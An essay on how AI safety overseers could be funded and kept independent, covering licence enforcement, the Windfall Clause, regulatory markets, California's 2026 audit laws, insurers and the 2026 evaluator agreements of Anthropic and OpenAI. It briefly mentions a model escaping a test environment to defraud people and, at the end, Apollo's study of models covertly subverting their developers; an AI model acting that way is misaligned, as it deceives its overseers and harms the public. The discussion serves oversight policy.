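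### Conditions and promises

A condition limits the permission a licence gives. A licensee that breaks a condition no longer has permission, so further copying of the software infringes copyright, and the owner can ask a court to stop it. If the licensee breaks a promise instead, it keeps its permission, and the owner's usual remedy is damages, meaning money to make up for the owner's loss.

The difference between a condition and a promise decided *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US case about free software for controlling model trains. A competitor had copied some of the programmer's code without giving the credits that the open-source licence required. The trial court treated the licence terms as promises, but the appeals court treated them as conditions, partly because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user followed them. The programmer could therefore sue for copyright infringement,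 even though he charged nothing for the software and had lost no sales.

A safety institution can't make every duty enforceable through copyright law by writing "provided that" in front of it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another US appeals court held that World of Warcraft players who used bots broke their contract but didn't infringe copyright, because the rule against bots had nothing to do with copying. Breaching a duty to let evaluators interview staff probably wouldn't infringe copyright either, for the same reason.

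The institution could avoid this problem by making a serious safety breach a ground for ending the licence. Once it has given notice and the licence has ended, any further copying of the software infringes copyright. The institution then has to prove only that the developer broke the contract and kept using the software, not that the safety breach itself infringed copyright. Similarly, a company that keeps displaying a certification mark after its licence ends infringes the trademark. Enforcement is simplest for a service, because the institution can turn off access.

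### Why damages are weak

*the windfall clause has a remedies problem* sets out the English rules on damages for breach of contract. It was written by a law student about a proposed pledge by AI firms to give away part of any extreme profits, and it recommends getting an experienced barrister's opinion. Damages aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. The injured party can recover a loss only if both sides knew it might follow from a breach and it was "not unlikely" when they signed. If a loss is uncertain, the court estimates the chance that it would have happened, and ignores it if that chance is merely speculative.

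These rules suit unpaid fees much better than safety breaches. The institution loses $10 million if a developer withholds $10 million in fees, but it loses almost nothing if the developer skips a $25 million monitoring programme and nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, the victims are mostly members of the public who aren't parties to the contract.

An English court can instead order the company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. The court can refuse, and normally makes the order only when damages would be inadequate. It also won't force a company to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. A safety breach is a fairly good case for this remedy because damages are so inadequate. But the order might come after the developer has released the model, and it can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

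Losing the licence is usually a stronger deterrent. Suppose a developer has paid its fee and is thinking of skipping the $25 million of duties. If the institution catches it, the developer loses the monitoring tool and has to rebuild it for $40 million. Let q be the chance of getting caught. On cost alone, cheating stops paying when

40q ≥ 25

so the institution has to catch at least 62.5% of cheats. If it tightens the duties until they cost $32 million, it has to catch 80%. Stricter duties therefore need better inspection, or developers will have more reason to ignore them. The deterrent also fades as the tool ages, because there is less left to lose.

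The contract could add a fixed payment for each serious breach. With a payment of $22.5 million, getting caught would cost the developer $62.5 million, and a 40% chance of detection would be enough to deter a breach. Commenting on the windfall pledge, Will Greenman suggested that an agreed sum like this might help when a court would struggle to value the loss, though he thought the injured party would still prefer specific performance.

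Courts sometimes strike out such payments as penalties. In English law, a payment is a penalty if it is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. That interest can go beyond money. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a motorist who overstayed in a free car park. The operator suffered no direct loss, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available. A safety institution could argue that it has a similar interest in developers running their tests. US courts tend to ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, which would be harder for the institution to show.

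### Suspension and termination

Ending Amazon's licence would cost the institution $110 million a year in the worked budget, so Amazon might doubt that the institution would ever do it. If the licensed product is a safety tool, ending the licence could also leave the developer's AI agents unmonitored.

The contract therefore needs milder steps. The company might get 14 days to fix a breach that it can repair. If it failed, the institution could suspend the company's right to show the mark or to use the licensed product in new releases, while existing monitoring and fee payments continued. A serious or repeated breach would lead to termination. A panel whose pay doesn't depend on the fees could make the decision, so that the institution's managers never have to choose between protecting their budget and enforcing their standard.

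After the licence ends, the company should still have to pay what it owes, keep its logs and let the institution publish findings from earlier inspections. Otherwise a company that expected a bad report could block it by cancelling the licence. A 12-month notice period, with fees still due, would give the institution time to replace the income or cut its work in an orderly way.

### Insolvency, competition law and distant parties

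If a licensee goes bankrupt, the institution is usually just another unsecured creditor for any unpaid fees. Collecting fees in advance limits the loss. The sale of the bankrupt company's models may be a bigger worry, since they could go to the highest bidder. The institution can't rely on a clause that ends the licence on bankruptcy, because US bankruptcy law generally overrides such clauses, and ending the licence wouldn't stop the sale anyway. A duty to delete the weights or sell them only to a buyer who accepts the licence would be more useful, although creditors might challenge it.

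The institution can go bankrupt too. Its creditors might then sell its patents or software to a developer, which would then control the licence terms it used to follow. US law lets licensees keep using patents and copyrighted software if a bankrupt licensor abandons the contract, provided they keep paying, but nobody would have to keep running the safety tests. The institution could reduce this risk by putting its property in a separate trust that takes on no debts and must pass the property to a similar body if the institution fails.

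Competition law limits what rival companies can agree among themselves. If Google, Meta and Amazon negotiated the fee as a group, they could be fixing the price of something they all buy, and a joint refusal to sign might count as an illegal boycott. The institution would reduce this risk by setting and publishing its own fee and signing a separate contract with each company. Koivula and Tlaie similarly want an independent nonprofit to administer their pooled fund, partly because competitors that pool resources can raise antitrust concerns.

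The safety duties could also raise competition concerns. If all the leading developers agreed to hold back models until they passed a test, customers would get some products later, and a competition authority might ask whether safety was the real reason. The agreement is easier to defend if the institution writes the test and each company remains free to leave. A company that fears falling behind may want a clause that binds it only if its rivals sign too, but this increases the legal risk because it ties the rivals' decisions together. The quarterly reports would create a similar risk if details about one developer reached another, so the accountant who checks them should tell the institution only what each company owes.

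Some parties will be beyond the reach of any court the institution can use. Arbitration helps with debts, because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty that requires them to enforce foreign arbitration awards. Arbitration helps less with urgent safety duties, and it binds only those who agreed to it. A foreign licensee could pay a deposit, and the institution would deduct any fixed payment for a breach from it.

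### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is the best-studied contract that would commit AI firms to pay for a public purpose. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that firms promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI, and that they make this promise before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, and particularly to address harms from the AI that produced it. A safety institution could receive some of it.

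The payments work much like an income tax, with brackets set as percentages of gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year. The firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. Under the clause, the firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion, or roughly $488 billion. They then suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching this point and would pay the same amount every year afterwards. Discounting at about 10% a year, they estimate that signing would cost the firm $649 million in expectation, though recalculating at exactly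 10% gives closer to $1 billion. Signing still looks fairly cheap, since this cost covers all future years, while Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in cash in that year alone.

A firm may soon reach the bottom bracket. World output now exceeds $110 trillion a year, so payments would begin at a little over $110 billion in pre-tax profit. Alphabet made $26.2 billion after tax in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $105 billion a year, which would put it near the threshold if the clause counted all its profits. A firm $20 billion above the threshold would owe $200 million a year. O'Keefe and colleagues included this low bracket so that firms could show they meant to pay, and everyone could see whether the clause worked, before the sums became large. A licence could likewise start with small fees and a few duties to test the reporting and inspections.

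*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a longer report that OpenAI helped to fund, argues that American corporate law allows companies to sign the clause. Directors must act in the company's best interests, but courts give them a lot of freedom to decide what those are, and have upheld charitable giving because it can benefit the company. Courts also judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. The 2019 paper compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been worth $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but that didn't make the grant unreasonable.

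This argument shows that a company is allowed to make the promise, but not that a court would enforce it. The low probability of a windfall makes the promise easy to justify to shareholders, but it also lets a company that breaks the promise early argue that the lost donations were too speculative to deserve damages. Licence fees mostly avoid this problem because they fall due every year and are easy to calculate. The company also gets something in return for the fees, which matters because English courts won't order specific performance of a promise made for nothing. For this reason, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem* advises against drafting the clause as a pure donation.

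Some critics would rather governments taxed windfall profits and let elected politicians decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but reply that the clause requires persuading only a few firms, whereas a new tax needs a political majority. They add that the clause could send money across borders more easily. The clause also leaves governments free to tax the profits.

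In *jan leike on the windfall clause*, a 2020 critique, AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues that firms would look for a way out of the clause, since a firm making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape it for a single year. Good drafting and monitoring can close some loopholes, but O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause probably can't stop a firm determined to break its word. An annual licence fee of $110 million is less exposed to this risk, because no sensible company would spend more than that to avoid paying it.

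Even without a loophole, a firm might decide to break the contract openly. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem* compares the certainty of paying 10% of profits above some level with the risk of paying that much plus legal costs after breaking the promise. Unless the firm is nearly certain to lose in court, breaking the promise is cheaper. The contract could provide for a panel of experts to value the loss, but the firm would push for experts who doubt that AI will ever be so profitable. The contract could also state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic possibility, to stop the firm from later calling the loss speculative. According to the paper, an English court would more likely than not reject that statement as a disguised penalty.

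The clause might also put signatories at a disadvantage with investors, who would get a larger share of the profits from a firm that hadn't signed. Paying in shares instead of cash doesn't solve this. A company can sell new shares to raise the cash, or use cash to buy back the shares it gave away, so its other investors are in much the same position either way. A licence fee creates a similar disadvantage unless the licensed product is worth the fee.

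The hardest case is a firm that sells its most promising AI for a lump sum, before the windfall arrives, to a buyer not bound by the clause. If the buyer acted in good faith, an English court wouldn't undo the sale, and Greenman doubts that a court would believe that one business unit might soon be worth more than 1% of GDP. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem* suggests promising a unique class of shares, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that money can't replace. That might work for a charity, but a safety institution that held shares in a developer would lose money whenever its findings pushed down the share price.

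## Private overseers backed by law, insurers or buyers

An institution can charge only so much for its patents or software before companies find it cheaper to replace them. An overseer can avoid this limit if somebody else makes its approval valuable. A government might require companies to hire an approved overseer, or protect those that do from lawsuits. An insurer might charge less to companies that pass an audit, and a bank might refuse to buy from those that haven't had one. The overseer then needs no patents or popular software, but its income depends on the government, insurer or buyer continuing to value its approval.

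### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) updates a proposal the pair first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would presumably cover.

Hadfield and Clark start from the premise that governments struggle to turn broad aims into technical rules. Under Canada's toy regulations, a doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Western governments have no test this precise for whether an AI system is fair or robust, and they mostly hope industry standards bodies will supply the details. Hadfield and Clark object that these details include political choices, such as how to measure discrimination, and that standards bodies don't answer to voters.

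Their alternative works as follows:

1. The government chooses an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, apply for a government licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires every AI company in that field to sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services. The company chooses the regulator and can switch later.
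4. The regulator sets requirements and monitors the company. If the government has authorised it to, it can also collect fines.
5. The government checks the results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Companies should then compare regulators on cost and efficiency, since every regulator has to achieve the same outcome to keep its licence.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The government would set a date by which frontier developers must have a fee-based contract with a licensed red-teaming company. The required outcome would be high confidence that a model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to produce biological weapons. A group of experts would define high confidence and revise the definition as they learned more.

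The scheme is much harder to apply to frontier AI than to cars. Car accidents are common enough for a government to compare regulators by their results. But terrorists may never use a model to build a biological weapon, and if none do, good and bad regulators will have the same record. The experts would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, so the government would still need much of the technical knowledge it was trying to buy.

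Hadfield and Clark expect nonprofit evaluators to respond to the new market by either raising far more from donors or becoming for-profit companies. METR, which they mention, would face an awkward choice because it refuses money from AI companies, and those companies would pay under the scheme.

They also concede that two or three AI companies couldn't support a competitive market of regulators, which is a serious problem at the frontier. If six developers paying equal fees were split evenly among three regulators, losing one client would halve a regulator's income. A worldwide market would help in other fields, but licensing regulators in more countries doesn't increase the number of frontier developers. In one of their examples, a facial recognition company gains access to Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates by hiring a single regulator licensed in all three.

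### Legal protection in return for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows heavily from regulatory markets but would make joining optional. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813.

In Ball's plan, a government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of industry. Each body publishes safety and security standards. A developer that wants certification chooses a body, which audits it once a year. In return, the developer gets protection from tort claims (civil claims for compensation) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. He expects the bodies to compete on cost, which implies that developers would pay them.

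The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so victims could still sue if a model escaped from the developer's test environment and began defrauding people. Anyone with a claim under a separate statute, such as a civil rights or consumer protection law, could also sue.

Ball argues that it makes little sense to hold the maker of a technology as general as AI responsible for everything people do with it. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive about half of what US tort cases pay out, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme.

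But the phone company comparison has a weakness. A phone company can do little about what callers say, whereas an AI developer can watch for suspicious users and train its model to refuse requests. Ball includes such monitoring among the safeguards he wants. His plan would also leave many victims able to sue only the person who misused the model, who may be penniless or impossible to find.

The two proposals also include different penalties. Hadfield and Clark's regulators could fine companies, which would legally need a regulator to operate. Ball's private bodies could only withdraw a developer's certification and the protection that comes with it, and the developer could keep operating without them.

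If a private body is negligent, Ball's commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses protection. This gives a careful company a reason to avoid a lax body, because it could lose its protection after another client's accident. But the commission may hesitate to use such a harsh penalty. If one body had certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong.

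Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit over misuse. Full legal protection is then worth about $40 million a year, so the developer has a financial reason to join if the fee and the safety duties together cost no more than that. Ball considers removing the protection for incidents that cause more than, for example, $500 million of damage. Developers could then still be sued over the worst disasters, but this developer would have no reason to pay, because the protection would not cover its $2 billion lawsuit.

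When the law requires oversight, a company that refuses it has to leave the market. The industry will therefore pay a great deal for oversight, although each company will still look for the cheapest licensed regulator.

### What the laws of 2026 require

California began with something close to Ball's plan but ended with much less. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a summary of the 2025 version of the bill, under which the attorney general would have approved private certifiers for three years at a time. If someone sued a certified developer for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless evidence showed otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a powerful defence.

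The final law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, contains no such presumption. An audit is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising them. No developer has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

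The company being assessed may pay the organisation at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. This prohibits a bonus for a favourable report, but the organisation may still hope that the company will hire it again. Each organisation must also report every year on changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

An earlier draft of the law, from 2026, would have helped an institution with strict standards more. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a state commission would have published one set of standards for basic legal compliance and another for companies that substantially exceeded it. Under the final law, the organisations propose their own methods, and the agency must state publicly that it isn't endorsing any AI system. A strict institution can still apply for recognition, but it will have to persuade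 buyers itself that its approval means more than a rival's.

From 1 January 2029, a companion law will allow only auditors on a state register to offer or conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines these audits as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the register. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law includes only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

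Under AB 1405, auditors pay the state an annual registration fee, which funds the running of the scheme. They will presumably recover it from the companies they audit. The fee could be large if few auditors register. If the scheme cost, say, $5 million a year to run and 50 auditors split that equally, each would pay $100,000, a heavy charge for a small nonprofit. None of this money would pay for safety research or new tests.

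The two laws regulate the supply of audits but create little demand for them, though that may come later. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards requiring audits and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

Illinois's SB 315 requires the developers it covers to undergo annual audits from 2028, so auditors will have customers even if no buyer or insurer cares about their findings. When a law requires an audit but doesn't provide public funding for it, the audited company normally hires and pays the auditor, as listed companies do for their financial accounts.

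The White House accord of September 2026 has much less force. A company that breaks its voluntary pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator risks embarrassment rather than a fine or the loss of legal protection. The accord also doesn't settle who pays, so an auditor could hardly rely on it to borrow money or hire permanent staff.

### Insurers and large buyers

Private demand for audits could come sooner than a legal requirement, as the nonprofit AVERI argues. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier AI. A business may want an outside opinion before using an AI model for important work, and an insurer may want one before covering the business or the developer. Investors might also ask for an audit before putting billions of dollars into a company.

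AVERI itself is funded by donations. It develops standards and methods for auditing, and doesn't plan to sell audits. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough for about two years. Its donors included Fathom and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and would benefit if more insurers asked for audits. Unlike METR, AVERI also accepts gifts from employees of frontier developers.

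An insurer can create demand for audits by charging developers less after a good one. Suppose a developer wants $500 million of cover, and the insurer thinks there's a 4% chance each year of having to pay it all. The annual premium must be at least $20 million. If a good audit persuades the insurer that the chance is only 2%, the premium can fall by $10 million. The developer will pay up to that amount for the audit and any extra safety work it requires. That wouldn't cover the $25 million of duties in the earlier examples, so the institution would need another source of demand.

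The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in the United States in 1866, successfully combined inspection with insurance, but boilers exploded often enough for it to learn which precautions worked. Frontier AI has no comparable record of accidents. An insurer also has limited financial interest in preventing the worst disasters, because a policy with a $500 million limit costs it the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. The largest developers may not need insurance at all. Alphabet earns enough in an ordinary quarter to cover a $500 million loss dozens of times.

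Evidence that insurers want audits is limited so far. In late 2025, several large insurers asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, which suggests that they would rather avoid the risk than pay someone to measure it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to testing against its own standard, but it mainly serves businesses that sell AI agents, not frontier developers. Exclusions might eventually help auditors if companies that lost their ordinary cover had to buy specialist policies with stricter conditions.

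Insurers have withdrawn from markets before. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left American vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to buy it at any price. He uses this to argue for legal protection. But a developer that can't be sued over misuse doesn't need to insure against it, so his plan would remove one of the reasons an insurer might ask for an audit. A state that wants insurers to pay for oversight therefore has to keep developers liable for some harms.

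Large buyers don't depend on liability in the same way. Ball expects developers to rely on their reputations when selling automated office work to companies, especially in regulated industries. He thinks government-backed certification could matter more to developers than an ordinary fine. A bank could make such a certificate a condition of every AI contract. If a developer expected $40 million a year in profit from such banks, it could afford to spend up to that much on certification.

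Buyers will mostly ask about risks to themselves. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak customer data or approve bad loans, and has less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. An institution that relied on banks for its income would be under pressure to test for the banks' problems first. A government can correct for this when it buys AI, since it is responsible for public safety as well as its own operations.

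### Why use private overseers at all

The best argument for private overseers is that governments are too slow and too short of experts to keep up with AI. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government agency struggles to compete for top engineers and would give those it hired little reason to take risks on new methods. A private regulator could offer them a share in a growing business, and it could attract venture capital, so investors would bear the losses when a new testing method failed. The engineers who know most about how AI systems go wrong now work mainly for AI companies, and a market for private oversight would give some of them a reason to leave and build tools for checking their former employers.

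Fees also grow with the amount of oversight needed. If another company starts training frontier models, it has to hire an overseer too, and a company that releases twice as many models can pay for twice as many tests. A government agency would have to ask for a larger budget, and might not get it. Hadfield and Clark partly blame a lack of money at the US aviation regulator for poor oversight of Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes. An AI institution with a legal role could expect steadier income than one that depends on donors, and wouldn't need to spend years developing a product before charging anyone.

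Private oversight has not yet proved faster in practice. California has given itself until 2028 to decide who qualifies as an independent verification organisation, and until 2029 to open its register of auditors. Frontier models will have changed several times by then. Governments can also write technical rules quickly. Hadfield and Clark describe how China followed its 2023 regulation on generative AI with a detailed standard that requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Nobody knows how the standard affects the models' quality or cost, but it is far more specific than anything in SB 813.

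Private oversight still requires public money. Hadfield and Clark accept that checking the private regulators will take government funding and technical staff. They expect some savings because a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. But there are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so supervising three regulators instead would save much less. The case for private overseers is therefore stronger for the thousands of businesses that use AI than for the few companies that build the most capable models.

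### What one institution loses among several

A safety institution that became one of several approved overseers would gain legal backing but lose much of its bargaining power. Suppose approval from any of them is worth $40 million a year to a developer, and complying with the institution's duties costs the developer $25 million a year. If the institution were the only approved overseer, it could charge up to $15 million. But if a rival charged $5 million and imposed duties that cost $15 million, the developer could get the same legal benefit for $20 million. It would then choose the rival even if the institution charged nothing.

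The government can prevent this by setting a high minimum standard. If every overseer has to impose duties that cost $25 million, the developer compares only the fees, and the institution can charge as much as its rival, $5 million. That is a third of what it could have charged as the only overseer, and it leaves no money for work the rival doesn't do, such as researching new tests or publishing them for free. The institution also can't raise its own standard above the minimum without cutting its fee or losing customers. Whether overseers become lenient under this pressure depends on how well the government checks their work, but even an honest overseer would find it hard to be stricter than the rest.

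Threatening to withdraw approval also becomes less effective when the institution has a rival. Without one, the calculation is the same as for the monitoring tool, and the institution has to catch at least 62.5% of cheats for the threat to work. If a developer that gets caught can buy new approval from a rival for $30 million, including the cost of the duties, the institution has to catch about 83%. Requiring other overseers to turn away an expelled company for a year would restore most of the threat.

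Some of the institution's work is also less useful when several bodies divide it. An incident database that covers two developers out of six will leave out most of the near misses that the other four could learn from, and buyers will find it harder to compare models if each overseer uses different tests. The institution might do better to license its tests and database to all the overseers than to compete with them. Its fees would then come from the overseers, and no single developer could cut its income by switching from one overseer to another.

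## What independence means, tested on the evaluator contracts of 2026

An overseer that could survive losing any one client is harder to pressure, but a developer has other ways to influence it. The developer might approve the people who do the work, limit what they can examine, or withhold their report. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and their terms differ a lot on these points.

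### Five kinds of independence

Each kind of independence has its own test:

1. Legal independence concerns who appoints and dismisses an overseer's leaders. The overseer passes if no company it examines can do either.
2. Financial independence means that the overseer could lose any one payer and carry on with its work.
3. Operational independence concerns who chooses what to examine. The overseer passes if its own staff pick the questions, the methods and the people to interview.
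4. Editorial independence concerns who decides what to publish. The overseer passes if it can report an unfavourable finding without asking permission.
5. Perceived independence means that an informed outsider would trust the overseer.

METR has a usable version of the last test in its conflict-of-interest policy, which *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes. Under the policy, staff should write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading the list. An evaluator would fail this test if people trusted it only because they didn't know who paid it.

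An overseer can pass one test of independence and fail another. Developers such as OpenAI can't cut the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute or replace its head. But the institute is part of the British government, so ministers can do both, and the government may want AI companies to invest in Britain. A small evaluator with one large client might be free to examine and publish anything it likes, but still close down if the client didn't renew the contract. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has its own leaders but needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of part of an Anthropic risk report.

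The institution in the earlier worked budget would fail the financial test unless it kept its spending low enough to manage without Amazon.

### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture bought in March, leads the work. Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to find flaws, test their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to staff.

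Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. The amount Anthropic pays Accenture may be different, but if it were $1 billion, paid evenly over the five years, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024.

Accenture could manage without the money. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) puts Accenture's revenue at $18.72 billion in the quarter to the end of May. At that rate it earns about $75 billion a year, so the contract would make up less than 0.3% of its revenue. On paper, Accenture passes the financial test more comfortably than any nonprofit evaluator.

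Faculty may depend on the contract far more than its parent company, Accenture, does. If most of Faculty's evaluators worked on Anthropic's models, losing the contract could put many of them out of work, though it would barely affect Accenture as a whole. The financial test should therefore apply to the team that does the work as well as to its parent company.

Accenture could lose more than the evaluation fee. In a commercial deal in December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's model (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damning report on Claude could discourage the clients Accenture is helping to adopt it.

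Investors seem to value the relationship at far more than the fee. Accenture's shares rose 6.65% around the announcement. Its reported profit per share implies a little over 600 million shares, so the rise added roughly $7.5 billion to its market value. Other news may have contributed, and the shares had already risen by about half since June.

Accenture is less dependent on Anthropic than this suggests, for two reasons. It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December deal (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025), so it could steer some clients towards OpenAI's models. Anthropic is also becoming a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and several investment firms had launched a company, backed by about $1.5 billion, to help businesses adopt AI. Accenture might gain if a bad report damaged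 that rival. But Anthropic could then dismiss a harsh finding as an attack by a competitor, so the rivalry doesn't make Accenture look more independent.

Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run, but for now it plans to work with different evaluators under different funding arrangements. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that the partnership is not exclusive, so Anthropic can hire other evaluators and Accenture can evaluate other developers. This is a reasonable defence of the arrangement, since waiting for a perfect funding system would mean less outside scrutiny now. If a paid evaluator and an unpaid one examined the same model, outsiders could also compare their findings, but only if both were free to publish.

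By October, Accenture didn't yet have the access that Anthropic had described in September. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out three tiers. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require some redactions. The third tier, which only METR had reached, adds employee-like access. Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

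Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's own four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, economic and operational independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. It's hard to see how an evaluator meets the independence condition if Anthropic pays it directly and also works with it commercially. SecureBio doesn't meet the condition on freedom to publish.

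### Anthropic and METR

METR refuses developers' money, so it pays for its own work at Anthropic. It does accept free tokens from developers, and Anthropic has given six METR employees computers and office space. METR has enough money from donors to buy its own computers, but the tokens might be harder to replace.

The six can use internal systems roughly equivalent to those Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits.

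METR also has strong publication rights. Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Suppose METR found that a safeguard failed in 30% of tests, and Anthropic claimed that the number fell into one of the protected categories. METR could publish the rest of the report and say that Anthropic had removed an important figure for no good reason. Readers would know to be suspicious, but they wouldn't know the figure was 30%. A neutral expert with the power to restore the figure would protect them better.

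METR had to negotiate for terms like these. Reuters reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The donations METR receives probably helped, since they allowed it to turn down a bad offer. An evaluator that needed the contract to pay its staff next month might have accepted a veto over publication.

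Developers do have a reason to be careful about what they share. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. But a small nonprofit that held details of how Anthropic trains its models would be a much more attractive target. Some of those details can also be relevant to a model's risks, so a company with a sincere concern about security can still withhold important evidence.

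METR's policy also can't protect it from losing access. Anthropic can't cut METR's budget, but if it took back the laptops, METR would have little new to report about the company. NPR describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. A licence could correct part of that imbalance. If Anthropic needed a licensed product and had to let evaluators in to keep it, it would lose the product if it shut METR out. Under the present arrangement, it would mainly face some embarrassment.

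Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. A team in that position has to choose what to ignore, and may rely on Anthropic's staff to point out what matters.

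The comparison with banks is also weak because banks must by law submit to examination by a government supervisor, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invite reviewers of their own choosing. A company can invite the evaluator it expects to be most lenient, even if that evaluator has complete freedom during the review.

### OpenAI and its four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that test AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements are much narrower than Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

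The AI newsletter thezvi quotes the scope of each:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. It will check four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
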